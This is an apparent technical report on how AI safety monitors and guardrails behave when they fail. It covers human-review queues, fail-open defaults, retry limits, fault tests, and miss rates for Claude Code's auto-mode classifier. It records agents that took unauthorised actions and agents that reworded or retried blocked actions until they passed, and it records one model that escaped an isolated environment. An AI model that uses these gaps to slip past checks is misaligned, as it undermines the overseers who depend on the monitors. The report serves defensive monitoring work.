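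In September 2026, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. That is fast enough to interrupt an attack that takes a day, but far too slow to stop an agent from deleting a folder. Letting an agent proceed under review is therefore sound only when the possible harm would develop more slowly than the review.

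OpenAI uses a different fallback when it monitors selected external uses, where it doesn't routinely send flagged cases to its own staff. Where automatic intervention is available, the monitor can pause the conversation and show the user what it found, and business customers can have alerts sent to their security teams. Users are well placed to recognise an action they never asked for, but they may not know whether a technical command is dangerous.

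### Learning to defer

Most abstaining monitors send a reviewer the cases they are least likely to get right. This is a mistake if the reviewer is even less accurate on those cases. In *learning to defer*, developers train the monitor to account for the reviewer's accuracy, so that it hands over the cases where the reviewer is likely to do better.

If all errors cost the same, the monitor should defer case *x* when

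*r*(*x*) + *k* < *e*(*x*),

where *e*(*x*) is the probability that the monitor is wrong, *r*(*x*) is the probability that the reviewer is wrong, and *k* is the cost of a review as a share of the cost of an error. Chow's rule, in its original form, has a fixed cost for every rejection. Here the cost of deferring varies with the case, because it includes the reviewer's likely mistakes.

Suppose a monitor is unsure about 200 commands a day. In 100 of them, it isn't clear whether the user gave permission, and the other 100 are long scripts. The monitor is wrong on 30% of each group, while reviewers are wrong on 5% of the permission cases and 40% of the scripts. Reviewers can handle 100 cases a day.

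| Cases sent to reviewers | Expected errors a day |
| --- | --- |
| None | 60 |
| 50 from each group | 52.5 |
| All 100 permission cases | 35 |
| All 200, if there were capacity | 45 |

A rule based only on the monitor's confidence would send reviewers a mixture of cases from the different groups. Sending only the permission cases prevents more than three times as many errors with the same number of reviews. Hiring enough people to review everything would make the result worse, because they would overrule the monitor on scripts that it judges more accurately than they do.

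Developers can also train the verdicts and the deferral rule together. For each training case, the system incurs either the monitor's error or the reviewer's error plus the cost of the review:

loss = (1 − *d*) × monitor's error + *d* × (reviewer's error + *k*).

Here *d* is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't. Training on this loss lets a small monitor use its limited capacity for the scripts and do badly on the permission cases, which it will defer anyway. The developers need examples with both the correct answer and a reviewer's decision, and collecting those decisions is expensive.

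The resulting monitor suits only the reviewers it learned from. If an expert on permissions leaves, or a heavier workload makes everyone less careful, *r*(*x*) changes and the deferral rule becomes wrong. The rule also offers no protection on unfamiliar cases, because the estimates of the reviewer's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy both come from the same familiar examples.

### When the queue becomes the default

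In the worked example for setting cut-offs, about 2,900 of 20,000 daily cases go to the fallback. If the fallback is human review and each review takes three minutes, a person who reviews for seven hours a day clears 140 cases, so the team needs 21 reviewers. With only 15, the team clears 2,100 cases a day and the backlog grows by 800. After five days, 4,000 cases are waiting, and a new case waits almost two days for review.

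Once reviewers fall behind, what happens to waiting cases matters more than the reviewers' judgement. The system is in effect fail-closed if commands wait for an answer and fail-open if they run in the meantime. Even with a review deadline, if reviewers can handle only 2,100 of 2,900 cases, the other 28% get the system's default action when the deadline passes.

Queues also form before reviewers reach full capacity, because cases don't arrive evenly. Under a standard model with random arrivals and variable review times, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision is

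1 / (cases cleared per hour − cases arriving per hour).

If one reviewer can clear 20 cases an hour, a case takes an average of 6 minutes from arrival to decision when 10 arrive per hour, 30 minutes when 18 arrive, and an hour when 19 arrive. A manager who keeps reviewers busy 95% of the time therefore causes long waits, even if unintentionally.

False alarms also prevent OpenAI from paging people around the clock for all traffic, Diario TI reports. Only alerts from the most advanced training can page someone at any hour. OpenAI pages people about other traffic only during working hours, and paging is switched off for internal Codex traffic. The company is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity by default if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

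A team can shorten the queue by reviewing the cases with the worst possible consequences first, or by giving one answer to many cases with the same cause. Telling reviewers to hurry also shortens it, but probably raises their miss rate.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 1,000 vehicles in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many stopped at junctions or in traffic lanes.

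Waymo's cars had a rule to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. But the cars occasionally sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and the power cut caused many cars to do this at once. The requests formed a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

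Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and says they worked in smaller outages. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, the company said about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time (Hawkins, 2026, *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*). Around the time of the power cut, its fleet had more than 2,500 vehicles across several cities (Cyprus Mail, 2026, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*). If staffing was similar then, each assistant covered about 36 vehicles.

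That can be plenty on an ordinary day. If each of 2,500 vehicles asked for help twice an hour and each answer took 30 seconds, the requests would keep about 42 people busy. If the 1,000 cars in San Francisco began asking every five minutes, they would need 100 people, and the rest of the fleet would need another 25. These request rates are invented, but they show why average demand is a poor guide to staffing. Requests usually have unrelated causes and are spread over the day, but a power cut affects every car in the area at once.

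Axios reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. A single event can therefore increase the number of questions cars send to staff and prevent cars from reaching those staff, a problem that adding staff doesn't solve.

City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo told the state regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

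The overflow reached people who had never agreed to be Waymo's fallback. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times and spent almost three hours on the line, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by Fast Company. At a hearing in March 2026, city officials objected that removing stalled cars wasn't their job, and Waymo's representatives acknowledged this.

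Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed, and called the incident an "operational management failure". Requesting help was reasonable for any one car, but once hundreds were doing it, the company needed a different response, and the obvious one was to stop the whole service. According to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), Waymo told reporters at 4 p.m. that its cars were still operating, then paused the service at 6 p.m. By then the mayor had texted its chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine.

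A robotaxi service is also harder to stop than a computer program, because the cars have to go somewhere. Waymo told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith distinguishes a car that keeps driving safely or reaches a stable stopped state while it waits for help from one that pauses where it is. A car that pauses in a junction blocks traffic whenever help is slow to respond.

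Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross junctions with failed traffic lights while sending fewer requests to remote staff. This reduces the staff's workload but also removes some human checks, so the cars' software has to be reliable enough without them. The company told the March hearing that it had also introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures.

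Waymo acted earlier when heavy rain flooded Bay Area streets in November 2026. It had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, then paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down, but the smaller fleet limited how many cars could get stuck.

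### Refused photographs in eye screening

Referral to a specialist can leave a case without any decision, even though it seems like the most cautious fallback. For example, a classifier can check photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, for damage caused by diabetes. If a nurse takes a photograph that is too blurred or dark, the classifier can reject it and refer the patient to a hospital.

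In this invented example, a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 50 of whom need treatment. The classifier refuses the photographs of 200 patients, and disease is as common among them as among the rest, so ten of the 200 need treatment. If the clinic refers all 200 to the hospital, the other 190 would make an unnecessary journey. If the journey costs a day's wages and half of those referred never go, five patients who need treatment get no examination.

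The clinic's records may not show this. Among the 800 patients with accepted photographs, 40 need treatment, and a classifier with a 5% miss rate misses two of them. Counting the five who never reached the hospital, the whole screening process misses seven of the 50 patients who need treatment, or 14%. A stricter standard for photographs could lower the classifier's miss rate but raise the overall rate, because it refers more patients to the hospital and many of them don't go.

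Retaking the photograph is often a better first response. A darker room makes the pupil wider and lets more light into the camera. If each retake takes two minutes, 200 of them add almost seven hours to the nurses' work, which the clinic has to plan for. If half of the refused photographs are readable after a retake and a remote specialist can read 60 of the remaining 100, only 40 patients would need to travel.

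The clinic also has to check whether disease is as common among patients with refused photographs as among other patients. Cataracts, which cloud the lens and spoil the picture, are more common in older people and people with diabetes. If 10% of the refused group need treatment instead of 5%, and half still don't travel, ten patients with the disease go unexamined instead of five.

### Validating the fallback

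A remote worker's answer can be wrong too. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites US accident investigators' finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo had told the senator that its driving system can reject such suggestions, but that check did not prevent this error. One incident doesn't establish an error rate, and all seven companies the senator questioned refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene.

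A fallback must have passed tests on the kinds of cases the first monitor sends it. These differ from ordinary traffic, so good results on ordinary traffic aren't enough. Suppose the fallback is a stronger monitor that is wrong on 2% of routine cases and 20% of difficult ones. If 5% of the test cases are difficult, its overall error rate in testing is 2.9%. If the first monitor then sends it only difficult cases, its error rate in use is 20%.

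The test therefore needs labelled cases like those on which the monitor abstains, grouped by the reason for abstaining. Reviewers should have only the information and time they will have in use, including at the busiest hour the team expects. The team should count unanswered cases as well as wrong answers, just as the eye clinic would need to count patients who never reach the hospital.

Some reviewers will be qualified to judge borderline cases but not unfamiliar ones. A programmer may be good at judging whether a deletion is permitted but know nothing about a newly installed payment tool. The system should then hold a payment until someone with the right knowledge is available, or apply its default for payments.

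## Handling missing verdicts and testing the default

A case reaches the fallback only if the surrounding software detects that the monitor gave no verdict. Code can easily treat a failure as an ordinary verdict instead, which creates a default that nobody chose.

### Defaults set by accident

Suppose a program blocks an action if the monitor's reply contains the word "unsafe" and allows it otherwise. An empty reply or an error page doesn't contain that word, so the action goes ahead. A time-out has the same effect if the code starts with the verdict "allow" and changes it only when a reply arrives. If a component that scores risk from 0 to 1 crashes and the code records a 0, the program treats the crash as evidence that the case is harmless.

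*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes an automated gate that tested a set of detectors before each software release. Nobody had set up one of the databases that the tests needed, so neither of the gate's two false-alarm tests ran, and only six of its eight consistency tests did. The gate counted violations among the tests that had produced a result, found none, and passed the release. This went on for about two weeks. The only outward sign was the short run time of 48 seconds, which looked like good performance.

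Jeon repaired the gate by making it compare the number of tests that ran with the number in the test definitions, and fail if any were missing. Jeon also replaced an old rule that passed a release unless the result was "false" with one that passes it only if the result is "true", so a release with a missing result no longer passes.

Some accidental defaults do no damage until someone makes an unrelated mistake. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage done by AI agents, reports two in its own test software. A misspelled server name would have silently dropped a check, and an empty list of runs would have received a label that counted it as clean. The researchers found both before they affected any result. The same software has a written rule for each time-out. For example, if a database query that checks the agent's work takes more than 30 seconds, the software records a failed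 check.

### The image detectors that failed

In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) built and tested QUORUM, a system that estimates the probability that an image is AI-generated. Its three detectors produce five scores because one of them, AIDE, runs in three versions. Each score ranges from 0 ("real") to 1 ("AI-generated"). A final model made of decision trees combines the five scores into one probability.

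At first, every detector returned 0 when it couldn't open an image. The final model treated this as a confident vote for "real", and these false zeros had also entered its training data. The team then decided that zero must never stand for failure, so a failed detector now returns an empty value, which reaches the final model as NaN ("not a number"), a common marker for a missing number.

The detectors could also produce NaN themselves, as AIDE did for every image because of a software bug on Apple computers. The code recorded no failure, so the system presented a verdict from two detectors as a consensus of all five scores. One document received a probability of 100% on one run and 2% on another. The system now treats any NaN as a failure. It also tests AIDE on a dummy input at start-up and moves it to a different processor if the output isn't a valid number.

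No detector failed on any of the 2,080 test images, so the accuracy tests did not show how QUORUM handled failures. On 2,000 pictures of faces, QUORUM was right 94.7% of the time, the same as its best single detector. Refitting the final model on those faces raised accuracy to about 98%, compared with just under 97% for the best detector with recalibrated scores. On 80 screenshots, neither QUORUM nor any of its detectors did measurably better than chance. The results on faces may overstate accuracy, because the real and synthetic pictures had different JPEG compression and a program could have separated them by that alone.

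Singh and colleagues therefore constructed 14 awkward inputs to make detectors fail. When every detector failed, as on an empty file, QUORUM correctly raised an error instead of giving a verdict. It went wrong on two images that only some of the detectors could process:

| Image | Scores missing | Remaining scores | QUORUM's probability of "AI-generated" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 × 1 pixel | 4 of 5 | 0.019 | 99.85% |
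| 4,096 × 3 pixels | 3 of 5 | 0.28 and 0.22 | 99.91% |

Every remaining score pointed to "real", yet QUORUM was almost certain of the opposite. It did attach a warning that some detectors had failed.

The decision trees caused this. At each branch, a tree compares a score with a threshold, and it sends a missing score down a default branch. Training is supposed to set that default, but the training data had no missing scores, so the defaults were arbitrary. With all five scores missing, the final model gave a probability of 99.95%, and with five zeros it gave 0.06%. Half the face pictures were AI-generated, so a neutral answer would have been near 50%. Replacing each missing score with that detector's average came closest to neutral, at 59.9%.

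The team also deleted scores at random. With half of them gone, the refitted model's accuracy fell from 98% to 73% with NaN in place of the missing scores, 70% with zeros and 84% with averages. Random deletion understates the effect of real failures, because the three versions of AIDE share image-preparation code and so fail together. Training the final model on data with missing scores made the three methods perform about equally well. But this training covers only failures that someone has already seen or imagined, and the model's response to any other failure is still arbitrary.

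Singh and colleagues recommend a fixed rule outside the learned model, under which QUORUM gives a verdict only if at least two different detectors have reported. It would then abstain on the single pixel, correctly, since one pixel can't show where an image came from. According to the paper's abstract, this rule prevents both failures, but two detectors reported on the narrow image, so the rule alone would have left the 99.91% unchanged. A second rule, which averages the remaining scores, gives 25% for that image.

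Two constructed images can't show how often such failures occur in practice. The study does document 11 silent defects in one codebase, and in nine the code represented a failure as a value within the normal range.

### What products ship with

Vendors often call a monitor for a chatbot or agent a "guardrail", and they disagree about what should happen when one fails to run. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience V1 API* describes a guardrail in Google's software for customer-service agents that blocks if its language model returns an error. If a customer supplies a custom policy, that policy's setting applies. cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide* describes a plugin for Prisma AIRS, a scanning service from Palo Alto Networks, that also blocks by default. The plugin labels these blocks "scan-failure" to distinguish them from real detections.

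When a check returns no verdict, DefenseClaw, a Cisco tool that checks what coding agents do, lets the action through and logs the failure. Cisco's *Fail modes* argues that stopping a developer's work whenever a service restarts is worse than a brief gap in monitoring. Mend's *Error handling* says that the security company's software library also continues after such a failure unless the developer chooses otherwise. Mend's *Enforcement* explains that, by default, the library doesn't stop a request even when it detects a violation, because it only returns its findings for the application to act on.

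OpenAI's *Quickstart* describes a similar library that continues after an error and returns `tripwire_triggered=False`, the same value it returns when a check finds nothing. Mend's library adds a field, `execution_failed`, to distinguish the two cases. Both vendors call continuing after an error "fail-safe", as the lock trade does for a lock that unlocks when it loses power.

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI let requests through unfiltered if its content filter was down or too slow, according to an October 2024 copy of Microsoft's *Content filtering*. The reply had the usual success code, so an application could notice the failure only by reading an error message in a separate field. AISIX, a gateway that relays requests to AI models, used to let requests through when a guardrail's service didn't respond. Since version 0.11.0 it has blocked them by default, according to its documentation page *Guardrail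 Behavior*.

| Product | Default if the check fails | How to get the opposite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google guardrail | Block | Set `fail_open` to true |
| Prisma AIRS plugin | Block | Set `fail_closed` to false |
| AISIX gateway | Block | Set `fail_open` to true, separately for replies in most guardrails |
| DefenseClaw | Allow | Change two settings, one for no answer and one for an unreadable answer |
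| Mend library | Allow | Set `raise_guardrail_errors` to true |
| OpenAI library | Allow | Set `raise_guardrail_errors` to true |
| Azure content filter (2024) | Allow | Have the application reject replies that carry the error |

DefenseClaw has separate settings because the two failures have different likely causes. An unreachable service may only be restarting, while an unreadable answer suggests a configuration mistake that someone should fix. Cisco recommends blocking only on unreadable answers for a strictly run system with one customer, and blocking on both failures for regulated systems that several customers share.

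All these settings apply only to errors, so they don't cover uncertain or out-of-range verdicts. Microsoft, for example, trained and tested its text filter in eight languages and warned that quality might vary in others. A prompt in Hindi would still have received an ordinary verdict, and no error would have triggered a default. A team that wants to hold such prompts has to add its own language check.

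A blocking default also does nothing if the check never starts. The Prisma AIRS plugin has a mode in which the AI model decides whether to scan. The plugin rejects any configuration that combines this mode with blocking on failure, because a scan the model skips can't fail and so never triggers the block.

### Rules for building it

The code should let an action proceed only on a readable "allow" that arrives in time. It should treat anything that isn't a valid verdict as "no verdict", a separate value like the "unable to determine" that Jeon added to the release gate. It should then apply the written default.

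The system should also record why there was no verdict. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) describes a simulated chemical plant that an AI agent helps control. Before the agent changes a setting, a safety gate simulates the next 30 minutes. If the change would break a safety limit, the gate blocks it and keeps the last accepted setting. If the simulation fails, the gate also blocks the change but logs it under a different category, so engineers can tell a dangerous proposal from a faulty simulator.

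The default for missing evidence belongs in the written rules, where people can review it. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks financial figures from AI agents. Each of its rules has a version number and specifies what to do if evidence is missing, and each check records a failure code and the evidence behind it.

The right response to an error may depend on the action. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) proposes a robot monitor that refuses ordinary actions after any error but authorises a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping or asking a person for help. The paper also warns that a robot's controller must not carry out the language model's command just because the monitor has crashed.

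For an online shop's customer-service agent, the written defaults might look like this:

| Action | No verdict | Out of range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State the opening hours | Allow and record | Allow and record |
| Change a delivery address | Retry once, then hold for staff | Hold for staff |
| Pay a refund | Retry once, then block | Hold for staff |
| Anything else | Block and report | Block and report |

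### A limit on repeated attempts

An agent that meets a block will often try again, and the monitor may eventually let the action through. If each attempt passes with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts passes is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

With *q* = 10%, this is 27% for three attempts and 65% for ten. To keep the overall chance at 10% over ten attempts, the monitor could let through only about 1% of individual attempts.

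Attempts aren't always independent, because a monitor that always gives the same verdict on the same input will keep blocking an identical action. But language-model monitors can vary in their answers, and an agent may reword the action each time just to get its work done. The limit should therefore count all attempts at the same result, such as refunding a particular order, however the agent words them.

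Retrying a blocked action can correct a wrong block, but it also gives a harmful action another chance to get through. Suppose the monitor wrongly blocks 5% of harmless actions and lets through 10% of harmful ones. If attempts are independent, allowing one retry cuts wrong blocks to 0.25% but raises the share of harmful actions that get through to 19%. Retrying after a time-out doesn't raise that share, because the first attempt produced no verdict. The system should count the two kinds of retry separately and limit both, since retries during an outage add to the load on the monitor.

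*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes guardrails that return feedback to the agent after a violation. Once the agent runs out of retries, the guardrails block the action permanently and send the whole history to a person.

A limit on consecutive rejections is also useful when a wrong rejection can do permanent damage. Gao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *AGM*, built a controller for a robot that must put an exact number of objects in a container. If the controller wrongly decides that an object missed, the robot adds another and spoils the count. For these placements, the controller therefore accepts weaker evidence of success and has a limit on consecutive rejections. It requires stronger evidence for objects on a flat surface, which the robot can pick up again.

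### Testing the default

A team can't confirm its default by reading the configuration alone. DefenseClaw has an older setting, `claude_code.fail_mode`, whose default is "closed". Cisco warns that the scripts that intercept the agent's actions ignore this setting, so an operator who relied on it would think the tool blocks after a failure when it doesn't. The team should cause each failure in a system with the configuration it will use, and compare the result with the written default.

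| Fault | What the tester does | Pass criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor off | Stops it and submits every type of action | Each action gets its written default, the log gives the reason, and staff receive an alert |
| Monitor late | Delays replies beyond the time limit | Each action gets its written default, and a late "allow" doesn't override it |
| Unreadable output | Sends an empty reply, half a reply, an unknown word and NaN | The system records "no verdict" each time |
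| Partial failure | Stops each component, then all those that share code | The system gives a verdict only if enough components have reported |
| Out-of-range input | Submits known cases beyond each limit of the validated range | Fixed rules catch every case, the detector catches the required share, and each caught case gets its default |
| Repeated attempts | Resubmits a blocked action in new words | The system stops at the limit and alerts a person |
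| Recovery | Restarts the monitor | Service resumes as written, and held actions still wait for a verdict |

Tests of fixed rules should allow no exceptions. If one refund goes through while the monitor is off, the default has failed, even if 99 others were blocked. A statistical detector will miss some unfamiliar cases, so the team has to decide before testing what share of them it must catch, and use enough cases to measure that share.

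Tests of the default can also fail silently. Bhardwaj and colleagues found a release test that never checked the program's exit code, which would have shown that the program had crashed. The crashed program produced no output, and the test passed because an empty set is a subset of any expected set. They changed the test and confirmed that it fails on a deliberately broken program. In another case, an automated check never ran because an earlier step always failed and ended the job.

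Jeon ran the 11 new tests for the repaired release gate on the old code as well. Six failed, which confirmed that those six could detect the original fault. Jeon also recommends always including a test input on which every check fails to run, because a rule that only counts violations will pass it.

### Watching the default in use

Once the system is in service, the team should track how often the default applies, broken down by reason and type of action. AISIX, for example, counts the requests it lets through without a complete check and records outages separately from real policy violations. Suppose a shop's default normally applies to 40 of 20,000 cases a day. A rise to 400 could mean an outage or a new kind of customer request. A fall to zero also needs an explanation, because the code may have started to record failures as passes.

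Counts don't show whether the default made the right decision, so staff should also review random samples of the cases it allowed and the cases it blocked, and check the recorded reasons. If most time-outs come from very long conversations, for instance, the team should add a length limit to the validated range instead of just retrying.

The monitor's own log doesn't include actions that never reached the monitor. For example, according to *Guardrail Behavior*, no AISIX guardrail checks uploaded or downloaded files, whatever the settings, and the usage records don't show that these files went unchecked. A guardrail attached to one model also doesn't run if the request is addressed to a group that contains the model.

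To find such gaps, the team needs an independent record of what happened. If the shop's payment provider lists 1,200 refunds and the monitor's log has a verdict or recorded failure for only 1,164 of them, coverage is 97%, and someone should trace the other 36. The monitor may never have received them, or their log entries may have been lost.

The agent's own log may be too incomplete for this comparison. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) cites earlier research that found such logs often omit retries, fallbacks and handovers between agents. That research proposed an "Action Coverage Rate" to measure whether the relevant actions appear in the record. Solozobov adds a check of whether each run's record preserves enough of what the monitor observed. In a synthetic demonstration, the check rejected a sparse record and accepted a fuller one, but this doesn't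 show how many gaps it would find in real use.

After any change to the monitored model, the team should measure the monitor's error rates again and repeat the fault tests. It should also repeat the fault tests after software updates, even if neither model has changed. For example, `fail_open` had no effect in earlier versions of AISIX on guardrails that search for keywords or personal data. Newer versions apply the setting to those guardrails, so an old `true` value that no one remembered to change can make them let through content that the gateway can't read.

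## A worked case: the permission classifier of a coding agent

Claude Code's auto mode is a good test case because Anthropic has published both its defaults and some of its error rates. Anthropic's documentation of November 2026 lists it as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor, which means many programmers rely on its defaults without having chosen them.

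### Which actions reach the classifier

Claude Code checks each action in a fixed order. It first applies the user's rules, which can allow a particular command, deny it or require a prompt. It then approves reads and most edits inside the project folder. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and tasks that Claude delegates to helper agents.

While auto mode is on, it suspends users' broadest permission rules, which could otherwise let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier. Anthropic reports that in June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands. Some 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed whole programming languages such as Python, which has nearly the same effect. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a project's tests, stay in force, and Anthropic warns that they can still let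 a destructive argument through unreviewed. An optional setting sends almost every shell command to the classifier, but adds a short wait each time.

### What the March 2026 figures cover

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the classifier's quick first stage, which errs towards blocking, and for both stages together:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
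| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% rests on only nine misses, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of misses in 52, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. It may be an average over several runs. The comparison between the stages is therefore rough, but the 1,000 synthetic leaks also show more misses after the second stage, about three times as many.

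Whether the second stage is worth those misses depends on how rare harmful actions are. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, then in every million actions the second stage releases about 81,000 harmless ones and lets through about ten more harmful ones. Using the first stage alone would make sense only if preventing one miss were worth about 7,800 wrong blocks. It might be worth that many to prevent a catastrophic deletion, since a wrong block usually leads to just one retry. But the first stage alone would block about one harmless action in twelve, and users can easily stop using the classifier. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions already started in a mode that skips nearly all checks. Keeping the second stage seems better for ordinary work, though the 1-in-10,000 rate is invented and the ratio is estimated from only five or six extra misses.

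These rates have a narrow validated range. The 52 overreaching actions came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. The rates were also measured in March, when the classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic now runs it on Sonnet 5 by default and lets users choose another model, so the rates describe an earlier monitor.

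Changes to the classifier can fix some old misses and introduce new ones. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response to Apollo Research's attacks. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

### The stress test on ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 on requests with a clear aim but unclear limits. Its 128 prompts covered four tasks: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a shared computer cluster, restarting services and removing stored files. The prompts varied in how direct the request was, how many targets it might cover and whether it concerned a test system or a live one. In one of the vaguer prompts, the user said that a stale job "could use attention". Each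 prompt had a fixed list of the targets the user had authorised.

The agent, running on Sonnet 4.6 in isolated containers with simulated tools, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 affected a target the user had not authorised.

| | Unauthorised actions | Of these, missed | Authorised actions | Of these, blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File edits, which skip the classifier | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
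| Actions that the classifier reviewed | 91 | 64 (70%) | 69 | 22 (32%) |
| All | 142 | 115 (81%) | 111 | 22 (20%) |

File edits, which did not go to the classifier, account for 44% of the misses, and the classifier's wrong verdicts account for the other 56%. Sending it the edits would not have helped much on its own. If it had missed 70% of them, as it did with the actions it checked, about 36 of the 51 edits would still have gone through, and the overall miss rate would have fallen only from 81% to 70%.

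Of the 51 missed edits, 49 came from the task of removing stored files. When the agent couldn't find the expected command, it edited a file in the project folder that listed the stored objects. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent simply used the tool it had and wasn't trying to evade review. Anthropic exempts edits because programmers can review them in the project's saved history. That works for source code, but not if another program acts on the edited file before anyone reads it.

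The test probably exaggerates this gap for ordinary cloud storage, because it used a project file to stand in for the storage service. Deleting a line from a local file wouldn't normally delete anything from a real service. But some teams keep project files that control live servers, as Ji and colleagues point out. These teams can write a rule that requires a prompt before Claude edits those files, since the user's rules apply before the exemption.

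The wrong verdicts are harder to fix. The classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed and 32% of the authorised ones, so in this test a block carried almost no information about whether the user had permitted the action. These pooled figures somewhat understate the classifier's skill. In the job-cancelling task, auto mode blocked 47% of unauthorised actions and 10.5% of authorised ones. In the restart task, the agent kept retrying blocked commands, which inflated the count of false alarms.

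One likely cause is that the classifier doesn't receive the results of commands, so it can't check who owns a job when only the cluster's reply shows this. Anthropic accepts this limitation, and its written policy for such cases is to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic says, for example, that if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the closest match by name, auto mode would block the cancellation. The stress test suggests that the classifier often failed to apply this policy. Writing a default into a learned monitor's instructions doesn't guarantee that the monitor will apply it, so someone has to measure how often it does.

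The 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, and Ji and colleagues say the same. The 17% is the share of overreaching actions that the classifier missed, among those that arose in ordinary work and that somebody noticed. The 81% comes from tasks that place permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and it includes edits that the classifier never received. Without those edits the miss rate is 70%, but the cases were still chosen to be difficult. A team's miss rate depends on its mix of requests. If a fifth of its overreaching actions came from requests as ambiguous as these and the rest resembled Anthropic's sample, the classifier would miss about 28% of them.

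Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, judged which actions were authorised, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. Changing the six disputed labels would lower the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points. The results come from only one model, one run per prompt and four simulated tasks. Auto mode raised the share of tasks that the agent completed safely from 29.7% to only 32.8%.

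### Missing facts that a program can supply

Ambiguous permission is hard to detect, but it is sometimes clear that the classifier is missing a fact. Before a command that would discard unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code itself runs `git status`, which lists those changes, and passes the result to the classifier. This gives the classifier the deciding fact without showing it everything else the agent has read.

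The rule that blocks `rm -rf "$VAR"` when the path is unknown also relies on information being visibly missing, but it covers only one kind of hidden effect. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a request to deploy a project by running a compiled program called `./tool`, which also overwrote a source file. In another task, a command to update a database also dropped three of its tables. Auto mode allowed both because each command was exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers had set the classifier to run on gpt-5.6-luna, so this doesn't show what Anthropic's default model would have done. But no model could determine what the program does from the name `./tool`.

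The method in *Shall We Approve?* runs the command in an isolated copy first and gives the approver a short report of its effects. In both tasks the report showed the damage, and the agent used the reason for the block to find a safe alternative. In the database task, the agent made a backup and ran only the update script. The isolated run added about half a second per allowed command, a small delay compared with the harm of losing a table.

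### The documented defaults

These are the main defaults in Anthropic's documentation for cases in which auto mode lacks a usable verdict, lacks a fact or keeps blocking:

| Situation | Default |
| --- | --- |
| The classifier gives no verdict on an action | Deny the action |
| A forced delete has an unresolved target | Block until the user names the path or Claude writes it out |
| A delete would hit the home folder, the whole disk or another critical folder | Ask in the terminal, and deny after two minutes without an answer |
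| Nothing establishes whether a repository is public | Don't block for that reason alone |
| The classifier blocks 3 actions in a row or 20 in total | Ask the user about further actions |
| The classifier is unavailable to review a helper agent's finished work | Deliver the work with a note to verify it |

Denying an action when the classifier returns no verdict disrupts little work here, because reads and project edits skip the classifier and continue during an outage. According to a May 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Error reference*, the response also depends on why the verdict is missing. If the classifier's model is overloaded, Claude retries. If the conversation has become too long for the classifier, Claude Code asks the user, or aborts the run if nobody is there to ask.

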